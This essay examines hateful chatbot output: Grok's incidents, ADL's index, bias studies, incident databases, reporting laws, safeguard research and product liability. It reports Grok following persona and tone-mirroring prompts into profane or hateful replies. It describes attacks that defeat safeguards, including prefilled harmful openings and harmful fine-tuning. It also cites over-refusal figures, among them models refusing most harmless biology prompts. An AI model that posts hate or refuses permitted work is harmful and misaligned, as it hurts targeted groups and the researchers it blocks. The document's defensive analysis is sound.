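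The two versions of Detoxify that the researchers used are also limited to seven languages in total, which do not include German, Arabic or Hindi.

Three people read all the flagged replies, but the paper describes no similar check of the unflagged ones, so the number of misses is unknown and could easily exceed the number of detections. If 1 in 1,000 of the unflagged replies were hateful, Detoxify would have missed about 400. Reading a random sample of the unflagged replies would give a far better estimate, especially if it included extra replies from 8 July. Some would still be hard to judge. In one thread, a user asked how the queen in a Japanese cartoon would handle "jewish subversion". Grok answered that she would tackle "any subversion" with bravery and heart, and only then objected that the phrase belonged to conspiracy theories.

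Even at *@GrokSet*'s low rate of 0.09%, a chatbot that posts a million replies a day would produce 900 flagged replies daily. The dataset includes view counts, so researchers could estimate what share of all views went to flagged replies. That share would reflect the harm done more closely than a simple count, which gives an unread reply the same weight as a viral one.

The people who read the flagged replies found that Grok rarely produced toxic text without prompting. In one pattern that stood out, persona adoption, users told Grok to speak as a character. One user asked it to translate a message of sympathy about floods in Nepal in the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words, and it did. In the other, tone mirroring, Grok copied the user's language. After a user swore at it, Grok gave a correct but profane explanation of why a dead animal's feet twitch in boiling water.

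Neither example is hateful. Both patterns resemble the incidents of July 2025, which xAI blamed on an instruction to reflect the tone of the post, and March 2026, when users asked for vulgarity. But Detoxify mostly picked out swearing, so the review mainly explains why Grok swears. It is weak evidence that Grok seldom makes unprompted hateful claims in clean language. This limitation matters on X, where *@GrokSet* found that users often asked Grok to settle arguments about subjects such as wars, vaccines and racial disparities.

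### What ADL's scores measure

ADL wrote its own questions for its AI Index. Its researchers held more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025, according to ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026). The chats covered 37 topics in three categories that ADL calls anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist. Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the ‘Henry Ford’* lists Grok, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 among the models. Newer versions have since replaced several of these.

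JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* lists each model's overall score out of 100: Claude 80, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21.

ADL's Index measures how well a model detects and counters harmful claims, so a score of 21 doesn't mean that 79% of Grok's answers were hateful. Outside the survey questions, a model earned the highest marks for telling the user that a request was harmful and explaining why, according to Digitpatrox's *Grok is the most antisemitic chatbot according to the ADL*, a repost of an article from The Verge. A model could lose marks without writing anything hateful, so Grok's 0.09% from real conversations and its 21 out of 100 from ADL can both be right.

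The researchers ran 15 tests, covering three categories with five types of interaction: survey questions, open-ended prompts, multi-step conversations, document summaries and images. Gizmodo reported that Grok got full marks on the anti-Jewish survey questions and nearly full marks on the anti-Zionist ones, but scored zero on five of the 15 tests. It could reject an antisemitic statement when asked whether it agreed, but help to argue for a similar one when given an article or a picture.

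This contrast casts doubt on simpler tests. In March 2025, ADL published *Generating Hate*, an earlier study of four models, which the Jewish Virtual Library summarises under the same title (2025). The study relied on questions about agreement and did not include Grok. Judging by the later survey results, Grok would probably have looked excellent in it.

Models did worst, on average, on document summaries. In one case, JNS reports that the researchers supplied an article denying the Holocaust and asked for a summary and talking points to support it, which amounts to a request for propaganda. ADL says it designed the tests to reflect how average users behave, "not bad actors", but few average users ask for help with Holocaust denial. The poor results reveal a real weakness, though they shouldn't be read as a failure rate for summarising documents in general.

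Some of the answers were bad by almost any standard. One model wrote a YouTube script in which a character said, "Jewish-controlled central banks are the puppet masters behind every major economic collapse." DeepSeek refused to provide talking points for Holocaust denial but provided some about the "historically underappreciated role" of Jewish financial networks in America.

Other marks depend on disputed judgements. The anti-Zionist category includes "Zionists helped plan 9/11", which is an old kind of conspiracy theory with "Jews" changed to "Zionists". It also includes the statement that Israel is "an illegal creation by the United Nations", a claim about history and law that many people consider wrong but that a person could hold without hostility to Jews. Digitpatrox notes that other Jewish groups and some of ADL's own staff have criticised its definitions. Fortune's *Campus antisemitism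 really was that bad and it peaked in 2024* (2026) reports that some critics also think the criteria for ADL's annual count of antisemitic incidents are too broad.

Without the anti-Zionist category, Claude would probably still rank first and Grok last. Claude scored 90 for anti-Jewish material and 62, the best of the six, for extremist material, while Grok scored below 35 in all three categories. The middle of the ranking could change more easily, since only one point separates DeepSeek and Gemini.

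The other dispute is whether a model should lose marks for failing to argue back. Daniel Kelley, who directs ADL's work on technology, told JNS that models should be "pushing back on different harmful tropes" as well as rejecting requests. This makes sense when a user shows a model a magazine cover blaming Zionists for 9/11 and asks for talking points, but less sense when the user asks, as in another of ADL's prompts, for the strongest evidence for and against a claim, with both sides "presented equally persuasively". For some of the statements in the test, that would be a reasonable request, from a debating coach for instance. If ADL had scored refusing, rebutting and producing hateful text separately, readers could have decided for themselves whether a failure to rebut should count against a model.

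ADL's press release praised Claude but didn't mention that Grok came last. Kelley said this was deliberate, to show what companies can achieve when they invest in safeguards. ADL's *AI Index* still carries a "Beta" label.

### Bias that no single reply reveals

Some bias cannot be seen in any single answer. Michael Gilead and Gal Gutman studied this kind in *From Myth to Model*, published in a journal's May–June 2026 issue. They had GPT-4 Turbo produce 252 American names, half Jewish (such as Ethan Katz) and half non-Jewish (such as Tyler Johnson), and write a biography of about 100 words for each. They then removed the names and any mention of religion, and asked the model to rate the characters' personality and social position.

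The characters originally given Jewish names were rated more competent, privileged, dominant and obsessive, and less likable. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes* reports that DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral gave similar results. Hundreds of Americans who read the biographies without the names also saw the pattern, according to Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name* (2026). This check is useful because the bias could otherwise have been in the model's ratings rather than its stories.

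According to The Times of Israel's *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says*, Gilead and Gutman connect this mixture of high competence and low warmth with envy and with stories about manipulation. They also asked models to match the profiles to well-known fictional characters, and got Sherlock Holmes, Walter White and Michael Corleone. These matches are striking but not very convincing, because popular fiction has many clever, cold men.

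The instructions may have exaggerated the effect. They told the model to imagine itself as a novelist skilled at choosing names that suit a character's traits, which comes close to asking for stereotypes. A model might not treat a job applicant called Katz in the same way. The models are also fairly old. Still, the study found a consistent difference between groups of texts that contain nothing a filter should block. No user would screenshot a biography of an ambitious financial analyst, and no database would record it, so researchers can find this sort of bias only by comparing many outputs.

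### Few comparable figures from the companies

Newer tests rarely measure how often hate reaches users. ADL's Persian study covered later models but gave no failure rates. Several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" under normal use on AILuminate, a general safety test whose grades each cover many kinds of harm, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Companies run their own tests, as xAI did when it measured Grok 4.6's compliance with harmful requests, but they seldom use the same ones. Stanford HAI checked whether the developers of seven leading models had reported results on nine public tests of safety, fairness and similar qualities. Most of the results were missing, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two tests. But almost all the developers reported results on the same tests of general ability. One excuse for not using common tests is that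 fairness depends on context, so a measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one. That is less persuasive for refusals, which testers can compare reasonably directly.

A company could publish a more useful number by having trained reviewers read a random sample of real replies and reporting the share they judged hateful, broken down by language and by whether the reply was public. Content filters could help find rare cases, as long as the reviewers also read some replies that the filters did not flag.

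### One failure, several database entries

Two public databases are meant to track AI failures in general. Human editors review each submission to the AI Incident Database, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, according to Stanford HAI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor that scans news in many languages. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026. Stanford HAI considers the AI Incident Database's records more reliable, but slower to appear and skewed towards English-language news.

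The AI Incident Database counts Grok's July 2025 posts as one incident. The record lists the date and the editor, and notes that X deleted some posts. It also links to the "white genocide" episode two months earlier and has a place for "variants", later cases with the same causes, harms and system. This makes it a good index to the coverage, but its 34 reports are not all independent evidence, since they include a round-up of late-night comedy and two copies of a New York Times essay, one of them machine-translated. The entry does not give the number of hateful replies Grok posted, so a yearly total would count a failure with hundreds of posts the same as a failure with one.

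OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how the automated system works:

1. A news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day groups them into events and passes on those that involve AI.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discards events that seem irrelevant, and GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, where harm has happened, and hazards, where it plausibly could.
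3. The models classify each article separately. If they disagree with the label for the event, the most common label wins.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and details from three of the articles.
5. The software looks for the ten most similar existing entries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD does not independently verify the information. It adds articles to an event for four days and warns that later articles are likely to be listed as a separate event. A scandal that stays in the news can therefore produce several entries.

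The OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025) puts Grok's weekend stereotypes about Hollywood in the same entry as its praise of Hitler on Tuesday, which may have had a different cause. The entry also includes one story about Grok misidentifying a film clip and another about a Turkish investigation into insults against President Erdoğan. According to its summary, xAI had retrained Grok, but xAI later denied doing so in this incident.

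The labels inside the entry are inconsistent too. When Grok blamed Donald Trump for flood deaths, the monitor classed one outlet's report as an incident and several others as background. It classed most reports about the Hollywood answers as incidents, but one as a hazard, on the grounds that nobody had yet suffered harm. People disagree about what counts as harm from speech, and the software applied different standards to different articles.

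Duplicate entries then inflate the count. OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Misinformation and Antisemitic Content* (August 2025) counts the July posts again, along with other material, including false claims about images from Gaza. OECD's *AI Chatbot Grok Generates Offensive and Harmful Content About Football Tragedies* (March 2026) covers the "vulgar" posts, and *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts*, a separate entry from a day later, seems to overlap with it. The OECD monitor also classed the publication of ADL's AI Index as an incident, although the answers in the index came from researchers' tests.

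A rise in the OECD's totals could therefore reflect more failures, more news coverage, or more stories being split into several entries. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* describes how media attention has moved between themes and does not treat coverage as a measure of how often harm occurs.

Errors about causes can spread from one record to another. Stanford HAI says in its report that Grok's July failure followed an update that "relaxed safety filters". But xAI blamed added instructions, and it is unclear whether Grok had a working hate speech filter at all. Someone who relied on Stanford HAI's account would try to repair the wrong safeguard.

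### Must a company report hateful output?

News coverage would matter less if companies had to report these failures. Two recent laws require some incident reports, but neither clearly covers a chatbot posting hateful content.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The start date in the Act is 2 August 2026, not counting any postponement of the rules for such systems. According to the law firm Freshfields, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The last of these could cover some hateful output, since those rights include freedom from discrimination.

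The main obstacle is the term "high-risk", which the Act applies mostly to particular uses, such as hiring, education and policing. A general chatbot on a social network is not normally one of these uses. A company that used the same model to screen job applicants would have to report a serious incident. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template for providers.

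Article 55 separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those that the Act considers a systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, whatever the model is used for. This duty is more likely to apply to a failure like Grok's. But the company or a regulator would still have to conclude that the replies led to a breach of a specific legal obligation, and a lawful insult would not be enough. A day of posts praising Hitler is much more likely to qualify than one slur, though even that could be disputed under the Act's wording.

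California's SB 53 is narrower. It requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text on CounselStack. The term covers only events such as deaths or injuries after a loss of control, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Antisemitic posts don't qualify, however many there are. The Office's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and there is no reason to expect it to cover hateful output.

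Platform laws impose other duties, and a court can order a company to disclose evidence once someone has sued, but neither replaces a routine report made while the logs still exist. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly in a common format, which would at least reduce the OECD's dependence on news reports.

### What a usable record contains

An incident record should let someone who wasn't there work out what happened, how large the failure was and which safeguard to repair. The July 2025 failure had more coverage than almost any other, and much of that information is still missing:

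| What to record | Why it matters | Is it public for July 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replies, with times and saved copies | Deletion can't erase the evidence | Partly, mostly through screenshots and news reports |
| Everything the model read before each reply | Separates a user's provocation from faulty instructions or fetched posts | No; xAI published the added instructions without the full context |
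| Model version, settings and filter scores | Shows whether a filter missed the reply or never checked it | No |
| Number of hateful replies, total replies and views | Gives a rate and an idea of the harm | No |
| Who noticed, when, and what they did next | Shows how long people were exposed | Partly; xAI gave the times of the update and shutdown but only "morning" for discovery |
| Suspected cause, with the tests behind it | Lets others check the explanation | Partly; xAI named three instructions but gave no test results |
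| The definition of hate used, and any disputed cases | Makes counts comparable | No |

Companies have a legitimate reason not to publish all of this, because the context includes other people's posts and sometimes private messages. They could keep the complete record for regulators and independent researchers and release a version without personal details. They can also remove a hateful post from public view and still keep a copy. X was right to take down praise of Hitler quickly, and xAI could have published a count of the deleted posts without showing them again.

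## Which safeguards work better, and what do they cost?

A company with a good incident record can tell which safeguard failed, but it still has to choose a fix. Researchers have tested few of the possible fixes on hateful text. Many of the most careful tests deal with requests for help with weapons or hacking.

| Remedy | Main cost | Tested on hateful text? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training that covers the whole reply | More training, slightly less useful answers | Yes, mixed with other harms |
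| Training the model to reason about a written policy | Extra computation for every answer | Extremism and harassment, mixed with other harms |
| Protection applied before fine-tuning | About four times the computation during safety training | No, in the case of VaccineBooster |
| Removing harmful training data | A model that knows less about the subject | Yes, in small models |
| Stronger filters | Blocked harmless replies, extra computation | Ordinary filters yes, constitutional classifiers no |
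| Testing and staged release of new prompts | Slower changes | Apparently not |

### Teaching a model to stop halfway

Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, and they tried to fix this. They retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat on artificial examples in which a reply starts to answer a harmful request, then breaks off and refuses. To test the change, they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer and let each model continue. The original model completed the harmful answer 42.1% of the time and the retrained model 2.8%. With 40 tokens supplied, the rates were 57.0% and 4.5%.

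In a standard test of general helpfulness, the share of the model's answers that beat a reference answer fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. But that test consists mostly of ordinary requests, so the score would barely change if the model now stopped partway through history essays that quote propaganda.

One of the eleven categories of harmful instructions combined hate with harassment and violence, so the result is weak evidence about hate in particular. The method should help with a long racist monologue, but less with a reply like "Every damn time", which ends before the model has a chance to stop.

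Developers can also train a model to work through a written policy before it answers. OpenAI introduced its version, deliberative alignment, in December 2024, and reported that its o1 model resisted misuse better and refused fewer harmless requests. Remedies rarely reduce both errors. One plausible reason is that a written rule can include exceptions, such as quoting a leaflet to explain it, which a model might not learn from examples of refusals. Working through the policy takes extra computation and makes each answer slower.

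A policy can have gaps, though. Grok's stated defense of its Hillsborough posts was that football fans aren't a protected group, and a model that reasoned carefully from a policy about protected groups could reach the same conclusion. This training also doesn't guarantee that a model will resist a bad system prompt, as xAI's audit of Grok 4.20 showed.

### VaccineBooster

Neither method helps much if a business later removes the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, but developers can try to prevent that in advance. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) proposes VaccineBooster, which combines two earlier defences in the developer's own safety training and doesn't require the developer to see the customer's data.

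One part, Vaccine, works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model. Harmful fine-tuning shifts them. Vaccine shifts them on purpose while the model is learning to refuse, in whichever direction most increases the loss:

shifted embedding = embedding + ρ × (gradient ÷ length of the gradient)

Dividing by the length fixes the size of the shift at ρ. The model has to learn to refuse despite the shift, which should make a later one less damaging.

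The other part, Booster, works on the model's weights. It rehearses an attack by calculating the gradient *g* for some harmful examples, taking a small training step towards them and calculating the new gradient *g′*. It then restores the original weights. The difference between the two gradients indicates how quickly harmful training would make progress, and Booster adds it to the normal safety gradient:

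combined gradient = safety gradient + λ × (g − g′)

This pushes the model towards weights that make harmful training less effective. The value of λ sets how important this is relative to learning to refuse.

Akram and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B safety training with each defence, fine-tuned it on 500 harmful examples and asked it ten harmful questions. Before the harmful fine-tuning, every version refused all ten. Afterwards, they got these results:

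| Defence | Refusals out of ten | Average score from OpenAI's moderation filter (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine alone | 3 | 0.411 |
| Booster alone | 5 | 0.401 |
| VaccineBooster | 2 | 0.315 |

The version combining Vaccine and Booster refused least often, yet the filter rated its text the safest. Akram and colleagues think Vaccine mainly affects what the model writes and Booster mainly whether it refuses. The evidence is better for Vaccine. Raising Vaccine's ρ from 0.5 to 4.0 reduced the filter's score from 0.340 to 0.221, whereas changing Booster's λ had no consistent effect on refusals.

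These results come from ten questions and one run per setting. The difference between five refusals and two could easily be chance (p = 0.35), and when Akram and colleagues trained VaccineBooster again with the same settings, it refused four times. The filter's score was steadier, at 0.329. They acknowledge these limits, and also that a keyword score rated some refusals worse than dangerous answers because refusals contain words like "harmful" and "illegal".

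A more serious problem is that the experiment didn't include a model with ordinary safety training and neither defence, so it can't show that any of the three versions was better than doing nothing. None of the questions concerned hate. All the fine-tuning examples were harmful, whereas a business is more likely to weaken its chatbot with innocent data. VaccineBooster needs about four times as much computation per step of safety training, but no extra computation to answer users. It is an interesting idea, but businesses should still retest their models after fine-tuning.

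### Taking the hate out of the training data

Removing hateful text before pretraining can keep a model from learning hateful catchphrases, but Dinan and colleagues noted that a prompt can still draw toxic text from a model trained on cleaner data.

The best results come from research on a different subject, biological threats. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents related to these threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models had much less knowledge of the subject, were resistant to 10,000 steps of training designed to teach it to them, and were no worse at unrelated tasks. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in their context, which would matter a great deal for a bot that reads threads on X.

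Removing hateful text from training data may backfire. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained small models on different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. More 4chan text made the models more toxic before any suppression, but it also made the toxicity easier to suppress afterwards, apparently because the models represented it more distinctly. After suppression, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text were less toxic than those trained on none.

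A chatbot also has to recognise hate to reject it, and ADL's Persian results suggested that it may learn to do so from texts that discuss hate. A careful developer would therefore keep those discussions in the training data and remove the abuse. But the program sorting millions of documents would make the same kinds of errors as other filters, and would probably delete some texts that rebut hate.

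### Filters that read both sides of a conversation

Anthropic developed constitutional classifiers to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written description of what is allowed and forbidden. Language models use it to write training examples for the classifiers, so Anthropic can change what the classifiers cover by editing the constitution and retraining them.

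According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the early version of the classifiers needed 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude conversations. At that rate, 10 million conversations would bring 38,000 extra refusals.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the filter read each part of the reply together with the user's message. They then put a much cheaper check in front of it. This check, called a probe, uses the activity already inside the chatbot as it writes, so it costs almost nothing. The probe's score is smoothed over neighbouring tokens to keep one alarming word from stopping an answer. If the score is high, the system consults a separate classifier and combines the two:

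final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Only about 5.5% of traffic reached the separate classifier. Paid testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the final system, which did best on both cost and security:

| System | Computation, compared with the old filters | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filters, scoring message and reply separately | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
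| One filter reading both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then a better one | 28% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a better filter | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

In a separate test on some 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the best probe on its own let about 1.4% of attacks succeed.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but the old type of filter refused only 0.073% of traffic in their own comparison. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. The main improvement is the lower cost, which makes it practical to check every reply.

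For hateful text, the most promising part is reading the user's message and the chatbot's reply together, which could catch replies that merely agree with a racist message. But Cunningham and colleagues tested only questions about weapons. Smoothing suits long technical answers but could weaken the signal from a three-word insult. A constitution covering hateful text would also be harder to write, because the same sentence can be propaganda in one reply and evidence in another.

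### Who pays for the false alarms?

For people who work on a sensitive subject, the rate can be much higher than the 0.05% average. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless biology research prompts in 91.7% of attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41.7%. The test included only 12 such prompts, each tried five times, but a biologist with similar questions would have found Opus 4.7 nearly useless for them.

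Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics. Anthropic also puts Claude Opus 5 among the recent models with the lowest over-refusal rates. However, it found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious hacking requests much more reliably but also over-refused more often.

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different filters, and the result for both comes from tests Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can get directly. The public gets Fable 5.1, whose stricter filters "will continue to block some benign or borderline uses", according to the card. Those filters cover biology and hacking, so they probably make little difference to someone asking about hate.

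Independent testers encountered such filters with the earlier Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one testing company saw Fable 5 hand over about 8% of all tasks to the older Claude Opus 4.8, while another recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August 2026, Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. It still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

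Few comparable figures exist for people who discuss hatred. The two best-known over-refusal tests are XSTest, with 250 handwritten safe prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 prompts that sound toxic but aren't. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses parts of both and averages the two results. It counts a polite evasion as a refusal, which seems right, since the user gets no answer either way. But the average could look excellent even if the model refused most of the questions about hate.

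*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) covers ten topics, including hate speech, and grades requests from safe educational questions to clearly harmful ones. The design is sensible, but only ten of its 30 basic requests about hate fall in the two harmless grades. A useful test would need hundreds of harmless requests, written with people who do this work.

The nearest evidence about such people comes from criminal law, where professionals have to discuss terrible things. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that an organisation can run on its own computers. Telling the models about the legal setting made them refuse more harmless requests, and invoking legal authority didn't help. Perhaps the models had learned to associate the vocabulary of crime with requests they should refuse. A prosecutor who explains that a threatening letter is evidence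 in a hate-crime case could therefore get less help than one who explains nothing. In *Useless but Safe?*, by contrast, explaining an innocent purpose made models more helpful, so the effect may depend on the model.

These drawbacks are a good argument for looser filters. Most of what a strict filter blocks is harmless, and it blocks people who study, report or resist hate. Refusing to translate a speech hinders a historian's work, but refusing to write an insult does little to stop a bigot, who can easily think of one. People who are repeatedly refused may also stop asking, and incident reports won't include the articles they never write.

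The argument is weaker when a chatbot can produce thousands of pieces of propaganda, and weakest when it replies publicly to strangers' posts. A company could reasonably use a looser filter for private translation and a stricter one for public replies. Anthropic already gives vetted biologists fewer restrictions, but vetting would work less well for this subject, because a schoolchild writing about the Holocaust or someone trying to understand an insult they have just received has no institution to vouch for them.

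### When poor filters delay a release

Filter quality now affects when some models reach the public. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it can offer Fable to everyone because of its biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Three weeks later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters. A passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* describes the filters as "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

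Anthropic gave up revenue to do this, which is better evidence of its priorities than a promise in a policy document. But Amodei's examples of misuse are cyberattacks and biological weapons, and nothing in the post suggests that Anthropic would delay a model over a weak hate-speech filter. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day after Grok praised Hitler.

### Releasing a prompt like software

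A system prompt needs its own release rules because a company can change it quickly without changing the model. In Anthropic's tests, safety instructions in the system prompt for its own chat service improved how both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. When Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded worse than earlier models to some conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic largely fixed the problem by updating that prompt. Because a later edit can also remove such protection, a new prompt should get the same safety tests as a new model.

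Software companies already have a routine for risky changes. They test the new version, release it to a small share of users and, if something goes wrong, stop the rollout automatically and return to the old version. xAI, for example, could keep the hostile threads from July 2025 and, before every update, run each one several times under the complete old and new instructions.

After testing, releasing a change to a small share of replies first catches some of what the tests miss. Suppose a bot posts a million replies a day, and a faulty prompt makes 1 in 150 of them hateful. The bot produces about 4,400 hateful replies if every reply uses the new prompt for 16 hours, but only about 11 in the first four hours if 1% of replies use it.

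Choosing how many flags should stop an update takes some care. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of hateful replies and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. In those four hours, a harmless update would cause about eight flags and the faulty update about 19. Stopping at the first flag would halt almost every update. Stopping at 15 would catch the faulty update about 84% of the time and halt a harmless one about 2% of the time. A fault that affected 1 reply in 10,000 would usually produce no hateful replies in such a small release, so the earlier tests would have to find it.

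A return to the old version also has to be complete. In July 2025, the harmful lines came from other software, so restoring the previous prompt file would have left them in place. xAI would have had to restore that software as well, or switch off public replies until it found the cause.

No chatbot company seems to have published figures on how many hateful replies this routine prevents, so the case for it rests on experience with other software and on arithmetic like this. The routine adds a few hours' delay and some extra computation. That small burden could matter in court, since many US claimants must show that the company had a reasonable alternative design.

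## When is a chatbot with failed safeguards a defective product?

In the United States, a claimant who shows that a safer chatbot was feasible must also persuade the court that the chatbot is a product and that its defect caused an injury the law compensates. For hateful text, the injury is usually the hardest of these to prove. Most chatbot lawsuits so far concern suicide, violence or sexual images, so applying them to hateful replies takes some inference.

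### Strict liability, warnings and negligence

Under strict liability, a company pays for injuries from a defective product even if it wasn't careless. Negligence depends instead on how the company behaved. A lawsuit usually combines several claims:

| Claim | What the claimant has to show | What it might mean for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | The product departed from its maker's own plan | A faulty update adds instructions that nobody meant to use |
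| Design defect | The plan itself made the product unreasonably dangerous | The company released a public bot without an output filter |
| Failure to warn | A missing or inadequate warning led to the injury | The company didn't tell parents about a risk to children |
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, broke it and so caused an injury | Staff noticed dangerous replies and left the bot running |

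A company can be negligent even if what it supplies isn't legally a product. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) cites a 2023 California ruling that social media platforms were not products but that users could still sue them for negligence. A plaintiff who fails to show that a chatbot is a product therefore has a harder case, but may still be able to sue for negligence.

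### What counts as a bad design?

US courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under one, the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. The test works well for a parked car that catches fire. It also works for some chatbot failures, since few people expect a general assistant to recommend Hitler in a conversation about floods.

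The test is less helpful when the company has encouraged people to expect trouble. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes xAI's early promise that Grok would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". A user who had read that and asked for a vulgar joke could hardly be surprised by an offensive one. Taken to its conclusion, the test would make it easier for a company to avoid liability if it had a bad reputation.

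The risk-utility test asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. Put roughly, leaving out a safeguard is unreasonable if:

cost of the safeguard < (chance of injury without it − chance with it) × size of the injury

The cost of a safeguard includes lost usefulness as well as money, so a filter's false alarms count against it. Suppose testing every new prompt costs $50,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a serious failure from 20% to 5%. If a failure causes $1 million in injuries, the tests prevent an average of $150,000 in harm a year, and skipping them looks unreasonable. But a court counts only injuries that the law recognises. If a failure exposes a million people to insults but causes only $100,000 in recognised harm, the tests prevent an average of $15,000 a year, which is less than they cost, so skipping them looks reasonable.

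Courts rarely do this arithmetic explicitly, and states differ in which test they use. Many of the chatbot cases are in California and Florida. California lets a claimant use either test, and under risk-utility the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's Supreme Court kept the consumer expectations test in 2015 and declined to make claimants prove an alternative design.

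National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) raises a doubt about applying either test to language models. Developers may argue that nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming, so there is no identifiable flaw to compare with a safer version. This fairly describes the inside of a model, but it is less convincing for the safeguards around it, because a claimant can point to a missing filter or an untested update without explaining how the model chose each word. In July 2025, xAI itself traced Grok's behaviour to three lines of instructions.

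### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The leading US ruling on chatbots as products came from a case about the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. In April 2023 he started using Character.AI, an app with chatbots that play characters, and he mostly talked with ones based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. Some of the chatbots exchanged romantic and sexual messages with him. A therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

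Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed one claim and let the others continue.

Character Technologies had argued that its app was a service. The strict liability rule that Florida follows lists cars, water heaters and chairs as examples of products but doesn't define the term. Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. In one case that Conway cited, a mother said a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. The court held that the harm came from the game's ideas, which were not a product.

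However, a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product. A person hit by a Lyft driver had claimed that the app was defective and had distracted the driver. The claim was about how the app worked, not anything it expressed.

Conway applied the same distinction. Garcia objected to things the characters had written, but also to features of the app. She alleged that it didn't check users' ages, give them a way to report problems or let them exclude indecent content, and that it gave the chatbots human mannerisms, including a display that imitated typing. Conway held that the app was a product for claims about defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

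That last sentence could cover almost anything, because any complaint about a chatbot's words can be rewritten as a complaint about the filter that should have stopped them. If every such complaint counts as a design claim, the exception for ideas disappears. A court could avoid this by allowing only claims about features that have nothing to do with the message, such as an age check. That rule would exclude claims about a hate filter, because someone has to decide which ideas the filter should block.

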